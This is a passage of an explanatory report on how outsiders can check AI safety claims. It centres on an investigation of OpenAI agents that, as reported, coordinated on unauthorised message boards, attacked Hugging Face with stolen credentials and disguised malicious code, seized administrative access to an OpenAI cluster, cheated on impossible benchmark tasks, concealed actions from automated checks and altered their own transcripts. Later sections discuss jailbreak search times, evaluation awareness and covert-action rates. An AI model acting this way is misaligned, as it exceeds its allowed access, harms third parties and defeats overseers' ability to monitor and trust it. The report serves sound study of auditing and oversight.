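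The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They received a copy of the message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. They also received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning text, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The investigators could not query the model that powered about 95% of the agents, an internal research model that OpenAI calls the "highly-persistent internal model" (HPIM). OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted HPIM after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions about the period from June 26 to July 13. The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information from their report.

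### How investigators found out what was missing

For the first visit, at the end of July, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts. When the investigators asked for more, it added about 200. OpenAI selected all of these transcripts, about 285 in total, by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain. This is a sensible way to find the attackers, but the results don't show how many relevant transcripts the search missed. An agent could have helped prepare the attack without using any of the keywords.

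The message board was a separate record of the same events, so investigators could use it to check how complete the transcripts were. On their second visit, in early August, they took 100 random messages and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators found the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with 2,000 random messages, about 300 of which were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those to an agent in the transcripts. Because its search missed some agents that were there, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30%.

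Shortly before the second visit, the investigators sent OpenAI an optional proposal for broader data. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing transcripts, saying that reconstructing all the requested data would take substantially more time. After the test exposed the gap, OpenAI invited the investigators back for a third visit and provided 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search. The search returned every ExploitGym transcript from HPIM or GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, that mentioned the message board during the week of the attack. Some were already in the earlier set, and the two sets together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

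The investigators then repeated the test on 100 random messages from the larger dataset. This time an AI agent traced 93 of them to the exact actions that had written them. For six more, it identified the likely author but not the action, mostly because the transcript had been cut short or had lost some activity when the system reset. It could not find the author of the remaining message.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that agents in the dataset accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. The first claim is slightly stronger than this sample alone supports, since one miss in 100 is compatible with nearly 5% missing. Still, the improvement from roughly 30% is far too large to be due to chance.

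The additional transcripts changed the findings. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Cotra said that before the third visit the team knew the agents gave themselves names and told one another to hold or stop, but not whether these messages coordinated anything or were a kind of play-acting. With nearly all the transcripts, they could follow a project from the agent that proposed it to those that worked on it. If they had published after the second visit, they would have missed the large joint projects that the attack grew out of.

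The test measured coverage of one message board during one week. The agents had used another board a few hours earlier, and some passed files to each other through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that passed through the same internal software. The estimate seemed right to the investigators, but they did not check it carefully. They saw only one transcript from before July 6.

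Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI that other researchers had later found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. According to his letter, these researchers suggest that OpenAI knew about the site by June. If so, at least some of the posts fall outside the week that the investigators studied, and sampling messages from the July board could not have revealed them.

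Even the transcripts available to the investigators gave only approximate start and end times, with no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated those from moments when an agent happened to learn the time. When they tested this method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but where known times were sparse, errors could reach several hours, enough to reverse the order of two events.

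### Altered transcripts

The investigators' search found that agents had altered parts of 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because the search missed several others that the investigators knew about. All the alterations they found were small, obvious tests. More skilful alterations might leave no visible sign, but the investigators argue that they would then expect to see attempts of intermediate quality as well, and they saw none. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on an imperfect search having noticed such attempts.

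The message board could have changed too. OpenAI copied it on July 20, and by July 19 agents had gained administrative access that probably let them edit or delete messages. The investigators think it unlikely that agents materially changed the copy they received, because the deletion attempts they saw all failed and the agents had little reason to try. But the investigators had no transcripts from those last days to check this against.

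A reviewer also has to consider whether the developer altered the records. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no signs of redaction. A hash recorded when each run ended would have been better evidence, because it would reveal any later change to the file, though not false entries an agent had already made. In October 2026 METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure, now that AI systems have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

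### AI agents as readers

The three investigators could not have read all the transcripts in six days, because most were very long, often many millions of tokens. They delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched the full dataset for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or trying to alter a transcript, and selected passages for the investigators to read. OpenAI gave the investigators free credits for this work, which they estimated were worth about $400,000, and eventually raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

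The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the investigators could check, and some of it contained mistakes. One agent missed a large amount of data when making an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators had no time to read much of the analysis on some topics, including how the agents organised their teams.

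GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to accept the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description. The agent that summarised the case did not make clear that the submission was malicious and deceptive. A second agent reviewing the case suggested that the summary might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the submission. The investigators warn that their account may therefore be too charitable about the agents' reasoning and deception.

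A more basic problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents. If it had tried to hide the most worrying evidence, the investigators would have struggled to notice. Cotra told Patel that their method was "completely not robust" to this. The investigators saw no specific sign that it had happened. One of them added, in a post on X archived by The Code, that they had had no strong reason to expect sabotage from the AI systems helping them.

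Readers could have more confidence in the findings if a model from another company had read a sample of the same transcripts and reached similar conclusions. Commenters on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* asked whether OpenAI had allowed such a check, and the published report does not address the question. Without AI readers, the investigation would have had to be much longer or much smaller. Wijk and colleagues believe a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but they say a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time they had.

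### What the recordings could answer

Six of the seven agreed questions resemble ones METR had proposed for such investigations in a post on July 28, the day before the agreement. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which is about the benchmark.

| Question | Answer from the recordings | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | HPIM (about 95% of agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%) | OpenAI redacted some details of HPIM's training and use |
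| What instructions did the agents have? | An ExploitGym task and a rule to use only the stated vulnerability | Whether training had taught them to follow other agents' requests was out of scope |
| What happened, and in what order? | A day-by-day account from July 8 to July 13 | Most times are estimates, and it is unclear why many agents stopped at once on July 12 |
| How did the agents reason? | Most joined the attack to learn about the grader, and some also wanted to help other agents; they knew it was out of scope | AI readers chose and summarised most of the examples |
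| Did they try to conceal their actions? | Often from automated checks, rarely from people | The search could have missed rare but serious cases |
| Did they collaborate? | Yes, in projects of up to hundreds of agents | Some communication took place outside the main board |
| Did the benchmark contribute? | Yes, because impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat | Nobody reran the agents on solvable tasks to test this explanation |

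The answers about models, instructions and collaboration are the most secure, because a few clear transcripts can settle much of each one. The answer about concealment partly depends on not having found something, so it is only as good as the coverage of the data and the AI readers. The answer about the benchmark is a causal claim. The transcripts show agents discovering that their tasks were impossible and then looking for ways to cheat, but not how often the same agents would have cheated on hard but solvable tasks.

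### What they could not answer

The agreement excluded several other questions, some of them because recordings were lacking. Logs from May and June would have helped show whether the July attack was part of a broader pattern, since agents had used unauthorised message boards during training from May onwards. Logs from July 13 to 19 would have covered the days when agents gained full administrative access to an OpenAI research cluster. Patel called this the most concerning part of the incident, and Cotra told him that all the investigators' information about it came from OpenAI's report.

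Even complete recordings could not have established what the agents would have done in other circumstances. For example, the search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did. Some of these agents saw no easy way to report the problem, although they had enough internet access to send an email. Researchers would have to run the model again, changing only that one condition, to learn whether the agents would have raised the alarm if OpenAI had given them an obvious way to do so. They would also need new runs to learn whether the agents would have done something more harmful if their plan had required it.

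Recordings of the incident also could not show how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and search the training data for similar incidents. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to test whether the behaviour changes. In the OpenAI case, the investigators had the interviews and transcripts that METR recommends, but not the main model or its training data.

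The agreement also ruled out any assessment of OpenAI's safeguards. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood had later spent three weeks attacking one of these safeguards, OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. They worked with the company and tested the system live, whereas the July transcripts could have provided only indirect evidence about it.

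### The dispute over the terms

Many critics objected to how much control OpenAI had over the investigation. Blumenthal complained that the company had dictated the terms and supplied data for only one week, and asked whether it had refused anything the investigators requested. Commenters on LessWrong argued that an investigation is not independent if its subject can redact the report, and that METR and Redwood depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access to future incidents. Several critics still praised the investigators, and the Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights*, which headed its discussion "Scoped to fail", made clear that it was not criticizing them.

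OpenAI told the investigators that it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrative access to its internal software repository that day, and July 13 because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. These dates make sense for an investigation of the Hugging Face attack alone, but they leave out the agents' later attack on OpenAI, about which the public most needed an account from someone other than OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company's own report covers events before and after the attack.

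Readers cannot use the two reports to confirm each other, although they appeared on the same day. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside assessment informed the company's analysis. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their agreement did not cover checking its claims. Matching findings may come from shared data and conversations.

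Wijk and colleagues defend the arrangement by noting that OpenAI invited them back twice and provided more data when they found gaps. They took no payment apart from the free credits. OpenAI let them publish at most thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, out of more than a hundred in their private report, so they paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. According to a statement at the front of the public report, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

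The investigators also acknowledge that their incentives influenced their judgment while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and the investigators did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They still stand by their substantive claims and regard the exercise as an excellent precedent for independent investigations.

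That defence is more persuasive about the report's contents than about its scope. The investigators disclosed the weaknesses of their data in detail, and their tracing test exposed a gap that OpenAI then helped to fill. But careful work on the agreed period could not show what happened outside it. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel companies to provide documents and testimony, and that would work with outside experts such as METR.

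Other researchers also need the transcripts to check the investigators' work, for example by repeating the tracing test or having a different model read them for signs of concealment. Representative Greg Casar had asked OpenAI to release its logs of the incidents. In a follow-up letter, he complained that the company had replied on August 31 by referring him to its own reports and the outside assessment instead of releasing the logs.

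## What live queries let outsiders test

With live access, a reviewer can test the "fewer than 1%" claim on new requests without the developer's help. The meaning of the resulting count of harmful answers depends on how the reviewer chose the requests.

### Choosing the inputs

If the developer has published its prompts and settings, a reviewer can repeat the test. A harm rate similar to the developer's is reassuring about those prompts, but the developer may have prepared for them. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) points out that testers may have to assume developers have already tuned a system to pass.

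New requests that the reviewer keeps private avoid this problem, at least the first time they are used. Sending them gives the provider a copy, so a careful reviewer holds some back for the next version of the model.

The reviewer can also reword requests without changing their meaning. A model may have learned to refuse certain phrases without learning to avoid the harm behind them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks evaluators to report how consistent a model's answers are across such rewordings. If the model refuses the published wording but helps with a plain paraphrase, the published refusal rate is a poor guide to how it will respond to users.

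Live queries let outsiders follow up on a suspicious answer. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) uses only the public API to audit a widely used language model that runs on people's own devices. No easily computed signal in a single answer distinguished the model's confident errors from its confident correct answers, but asking the same question several times and comparing the answers helped. The audit covers the configuration available to app developers and does not dispute the vendor's results for private configurations.

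Follow-up questions help a reviewer understand a failure, but the reviewer has to leave them out when estimating the failure rate. They are more likely than other questions to produce failures, because the reviewer asks them only after seeing something wrong.

### How many clean answers are enough

Suppose a model fails on a share p of requests in a category, and a reviewer draws n requests independently and at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. If the reviewer sees none, the 95% upper bound on p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the value at which that chance falls to 5%. For large n the bound is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. The reviewer needs 299 answers with no failures to support a claim that the failure rate is under 1%, and 2,995 to support a claim that it is under 0.1%.

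| Queries, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a model with a true rate of 0.1% gives this result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 74% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 5% |

AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100. Either is large enough to support a claim that harm occurs in under 1% of requests, but not under 0.1%. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 requests, a reviewer would need nearly 300,000 clean answers. Kaur argues that for harms this rare, the field should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

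A model that satisfies the claim can easily fail this test. If the true rate is 0.5%, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 299 is about 78%. A reviewer who expects this can plan a test of 473 queries that allows one harmful answer. The reviewer has to decide this beforehand, since extending a test until it passes is a form of selection. To reject "fewer than 1%" with similar confidence, the reviewer would need at least seven harmful answers in 299, and one to six would leave the claim undecided.

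Near-copies among the requests weaken the bound. If the requests come in families of ten paraphrases and answers within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9. The 299 requests then count as about 157 independent requests, which support a bound of about 1.9%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough approximation.

Repeated answers to one prompt are an extreme case of clustering. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. The card reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card did not report how many of them were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate how many prompts of this kind produce a harmful response, but not how often a user would receive one.

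The bound covers only the kind of input that the reviewer sampled. After 299 clean answers in English, the harm rate in other languages could still be anything. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This is expected, since most people don't ask chatbots for harmful help. A comparison with real attackers' prompts would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

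### Random sampling and adaptive search

A person trying to misuse a model tries a request, reads the refusal and tries something else. Testers who imitate this are searching adaptively, which is much better than random sampling at finding rare failures. But the share of their attempts that succeed does not estimate the failure rate for any population of users, because each attempt depends on the answers before it.

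One reproducible counterexample from such a search refutes a claim that a model never gives harmful help. It has to be reproducible so that others can rule out a grading mistake or a temporary fault in the service. It does not refute a claim that the model gives harmful help on fewer than 1% of prompts, even if the prompt works every time, because that prompt might be one in 10,000. However, a low rate offers little protection if people can share the prompt that works.

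An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret. Kaur points out that an expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial rather than 100. That trial's value as evidence depends on how well the search distinguishes unsafe models from acceptable ones. In a hypothetical example, a search finds harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. If the search instead finds harm in 85% of acceptable models, the odds rise only by half. Testers can measure how often their method detects unsafe models by trying it on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result.

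Testers can instead report how much effort a successful search took. The UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says AISI's testers found a way round the safeguards of every system they tested. The time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting past a model's safety rules, rose about 40-fold between model generations. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models. The time also varied by subject, with jailbreaks taking 5 hours to find for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

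These times are more informative than just saying that safeguards failed, but they come from skilled testers using 2025 methods. A member of the public might need longer, and a better-equipped attacker might need less time. AISI also works with developers, and its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities.

Some adaptive methods are designed to estimate a rate or a similar quantity. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) presents one for measuring whether a model treats groups of people differently. The method needed about a tenth as many queries as ordinary sampling, although it works best when the auditor has a second model similar to the one under test. Its bounds hold only for the chosen measure and population of inputs, at the time of the audit.

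### The GAO's test of four chatbots

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran an adaptive search on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its investigators posed as people planning a mass-casualty attack or an attack on the electricity grid. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that all four chatbots refused some requests at first. Within 12 hours of testing each one, the investigators obtained information that the GAO said could help plan such attacks.

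The result contradicts any claim that these safeguards reliably stop a persistent user. It gives no failure rate, and the GAO said the exercise was not statistically representative. Readers also can't use it to rank the chatbots, since the GAO tested each one on only one of the two scenarios and did not reveal which chatbot produced which results.

The companies mostly disputed what the results meant. Anthropic asked whether the chatbots had offered any advantage over ordinary internet searches, which the GAO had not set out to measure. OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently distinguish ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators and outside research. Both objections are reasonable, but readers would need to see the conversations to assess OpenAI's objection, and the GAO withheld its prompts and techniques so that nobody could copy them.

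OpenAI also sent the requests behind 325 of the responses to its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. This is evidence that the old requests work less well on Astra. But the investigators wrote those requests for older models and would presumably have tried something different if Astra had refused. Only a new search could show whether 12 hours would still be enough.

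### Tests of child-safety promises

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, mostly uses fixed sets of prompts. For *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, CCDH researchers wrote 60 prompts for three simulated teenagers, about self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. They sent each prompt 20 times through the API and classed 53% of the 1,200 responses as harmful.

Repeating the prompts accounts well for random variation. If a prompt produces a harmful answer 5% of the time, a single attempt will probably miss it, while 20 attempts have a 64% chance of catching it. But the 1,200 responses are evidence about only the 60 prompts used, which CCDH chose to probe dangerous subjects. The API may also lack some of the ChatGPT app's protections, so the 53% may not apply to the product that teenagers use.

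Outsiders can also check a company's claim that a new model is safer than the old one. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that CCDH sent the same 120 prompts to GPT-5 and its predecessor, GPT-4o. GPT-5 was more likely to give harmful answers, although OpenAI had said that its newer models were safer. Using the same prompts for both models is fairer than comparing two separate studies, but 120 prompts are enough only when the difference is large. Kaur calculates that a tester would need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%.

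In November 2026, CCDH tested specific promises OpenAI had made about protecting children. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) says that 41% of responses were harmful, rising to 82% when the testers used simple techniques to get round the safeguards. Neither figure measures how often real children get harmful responses, because children ask different questions. The gap between the figures is more informative, because it suggests that much of the protection depended on users not trying to avoid it.

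CCDH also found that ChatGPT almost never notified parents when a simulated child appeared to be in crisis, although OpenAI had promised it would. This finding depends much less on the exact mix of prompts. If the testers linked the accounts as a real family would, failure in almost every case is hard to reconcile with the promise.

An average over several chatbots can hide large differences between them. When CCDH and CNN tested chatbots with simulated users planning violence, the chatbots gave practical help in about 75% of responses, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time, while Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its responses.

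### The same model in another set-up

Companies often place a model inside a scaffold, a program that calls the model several times and passes text between the calls. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether safety scores for the bare model still hold inside a scaffold. The study used six models as they stood in February 2026, four benchmarks and three scaffolds, and produced 60,112 scored answers. It required only ordinary API access.

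Two of the scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, map-reduce, lowered it from 75.9% to 68.6%. Map-reduce has the model split a question into parts, answer each separately and then combine the answers.

The largest drop was on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of whether a model chooses true answers over popular misconceptions. The average score fell from 83.5% to 64.2%. Individual models lost between 1 and 38 points, with DeepSeek V3.2 losing the most and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each losing about 24.

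These losses do not necessarily mean the models became less truthful. Gringras traced the text passing between calls and found that the calls answering the separate parts almost never received the multiple-choice options. Only the final call received the whole question. Gringras then reran 200 questions from TruthfulQA and BBQ, a bias benchmark, with the options restored.

| Model | Safe answers out of 200, no scaffold | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
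|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models and none of it for Llama 4. Missing options seem to explain much of the drop. However, the new prompts also told the model to consider the options, which may have had its own effect. A company that used this scaffold would get worse answers whatever the cause, but it could fix missing options more easily than a fault in the model.

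The results on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user's opinions, are a stronger argument for testing each configuration. Under map-reduce, the share of answers that resisted the user's view fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. The average over five models barely changed, so someone who looked only at the average would conclude that the scaffold made no difference.

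Instructions alone can have a large effect on accuracy. In a further experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and changed only how forcefully the prompts told the model to check for bias. Compared with no scaffold, the most forceful version lowered accuracy on BBQ for all six models, by between 2.3 and 22.0 points. Most of the loss came from questions whose answer was in the passage, because models more often replied that they could not tell. A developer who added such an instruction to make a product safer might not expect it to lower accuracy.

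Outsiders' tests can also go wrong. In a smaller comparison of commercial agent software, Gringras's scoring program counted the word "I" in sentences such as "I can determine that" as a choice of option I. This created a 48-point gap between two products, and correcting the error shrank the gap to 15 points. Gringras found the mistake by reading the raw answers, so outside testers should publish their records too. Gringras also built the main test software largely with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Leaving Opus out reduces the average map-reduce loss from 7.3 to 5.6 points.

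### The limits of public access

Public users can test a model only with the safeguards its developer has applied. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company gave selected testers early versions of models, some with fewer safeguards. Several organisations could also read the model's reasoning directly, which helped them look for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. Public users usually can't see that reasoning, so when they get a harmless answer, they are less likely to notice if the model recognised a test.

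In return for their access, selected testers let OpenAI review and approve what they publish. OpenAI's sample contract, however, exempts non-commercial research on generally available versions from the confidentiality terms. Selected testers may also have very little time. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra before release and received four. Under the evaluators' own standard, at least 20 are often necessary. A public tester can take months if the company doesn't close the account or change the model. Gringras discarded 2,000 answers because they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro.

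Providers also limit how many requests a user can send, and their filters may block some before the model answers. These limits can affect which questions testers ask. Kaur describes a smaller Chinese version of SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test, prepared for use with commercial services. It leaves out questions containing highly sensitive keywords and keeps 300 in each of seven categories. A good score on that version is weak evidence of how a model handles the most sensitive questions.

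Random variation in a model's responses makes small tests harder to interpret. Testers can often reduce it by setting the sampling temperature to zero, but Gringras could not do this for GPT-5.2, which has no such setting. When testers can't set the temperature, they have to repeat prompts, which leaves fewer queries for new prompts.

Repeating a test costs much more for agents than for short questions. The agent runs by Kapoor and colleagues cost about $1.84 each on average, so 2,995 of them would cost about $5,500. At $50 a run, which a long task might cost, the same test would cost about $150,000. If a reviewer could afford only 20 runs and none failed, they could rule out only failure rates above about 14%.

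## What a model's outputs alone do not reveal

Saved records and live queries both show how a model behaves when tested. Either can support the "fewer than 1%" claim only if the model treats test requests and real ones alike. Other safety claims concern things a test may never reveal, such as whether a model has a hidden aim, whether it believes what it tells users, or how it acts when it sees no sign that anyone is checking.

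Asking the model doesn't settle these questions. AISI has tested whether models cheat, meaning that they complete a task by exploiting a flaw in it or its surroundings. Every model tested tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, and their reasoning text often did not mention it.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, makes test results harder to interpret. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, worse, or the same, so it helps to measure this ability separately from its effects on behaviour.

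In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured only how well models can tell tests from real use. They asked 12 models where each of 746 transcripts came from, with 413 taken from tests and 333 from real use. They report AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

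These scores measure what models can do when someone raises the subject, not how often they consider it unprompted. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the models answered honestly. Their real transcripts came from public collections. The results depended partly on which model wrote a transcript. For example, all the judges found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use.

Researchers can also look in a model's reasoning text for signs that it is aware of being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that by this measure Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. But a model can recognise a test without writing that down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on the activations of six models separated test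 prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which found unwritten awareness at a rate of 6.5% and written awareness at 0.8%.

To learn whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, researchers have to alter that awareness and measure the effect. Apollo and OpenAI did this by editing the reasoning text of OpenAI's o3 and counting covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages.

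Models' awareness of being tested makes some published improvements harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported that a new training method had cut o3's covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, but warned that the models' growing awareness of tests might have affected the result. If so, some of the improvement might not carry over to real use.

Outsiders can run a cruder version of the experiment through ordinary live access. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task containing a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days,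 and peralice calls it very tentative. Users can add a hint that the model is being tested but cannot remove a suspicion it already has, so the 34% may understate how often Fable 5.2 would take such a shortcut in real work.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar cases from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Yet all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

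The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only approximately match test cases to real ones. The test was still useful for comparing models, since those that did better on it also tended to do better in real use, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*.

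An outsider who sees only a model's test score can't correct it by assuming that real behaviour is somewhat worse, because the error may go either way and its size varies from model to model.

### Access, queries and computing power

Apollo's experiment with o3 required control over the model's reasoning, which ordinary users don't have. Many proposals for outside audits are based on the idea that more such access makes an audit better. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested that idea in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, and also varied the auditor's number of queries and computing power.

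In the study, each auditor was simulated by a probe, a small neural network that takes whatever the auditor can see and estimates what the auditor wants to know. At the lowest access level, the probe receives only the model's final output. The next level adds the model's raw score or word probabilities. Further levels add the activations of the model's hidden layers, the stages of computation between input and output, starting with the layer nearest the output. The number of parameters in the probe represents the auditor's computing power.

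| Task | Models audited | Queries | Parameters in the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect an answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

Goyal and colleagues trained probes for every combination of the three resources, repeating each one 64 times with different random choices. They drew lines joining combinations that performed equally well. If a line joins a combination with deep access and few queries to one with little access and many queries, an auditor can make up for limited access with more queries.

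The fairness gap is the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. To get gaps of many sizes, Goyal and colleagues during training rewarded some classifiers for having a gap and penalised others for it. They then measured how far the probe's estimate was from the true gap, on average, for classifiers not used to train the probe.

Larger probes reduced this error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the probe was fairly large, while access to internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Internals helped less because the gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, which already contain the necessary information. The "fewer than 1%" claim is also about an average over outputs, so a reviewer would probably gain more from extra requests than from seeing the model's activations.

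**Answers to a different input.** In the second task, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to some other input. Goyal and colleagues made the swap hard to spot by choosing the most similar input that received the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. The probe had to separate swapped responses from honest ones.

With final predictions alone, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing, however many queries or parameters the probe had. A "yes" computed on the wrong input looks the same as a "yes" computed on the right one, so detecting the swap would require the answer the model should have given. Averaged over all amounts of data and computing power, adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer added another 0.05, perhaps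 because it is closest to the input and retains details that later layers lose. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

These gains bring the average to only about 0.7, so even full access to the hidden layers left many swaps undetected. The simulated developer was also fairly naive, since it handed over genuine activations from the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues expect that catching a developer who fabricates activations would take a more sophisticated probe and checks across many samples. A real outsider could also send the same input through an ordinary customer account and compare the answers, which the experiment did not include. Technical proofs of which model ran are another way to address the problem.

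**Lies.** For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used existing transcripts in which a user asks a language model whether a statement is true. A hidden system prompt instructs the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

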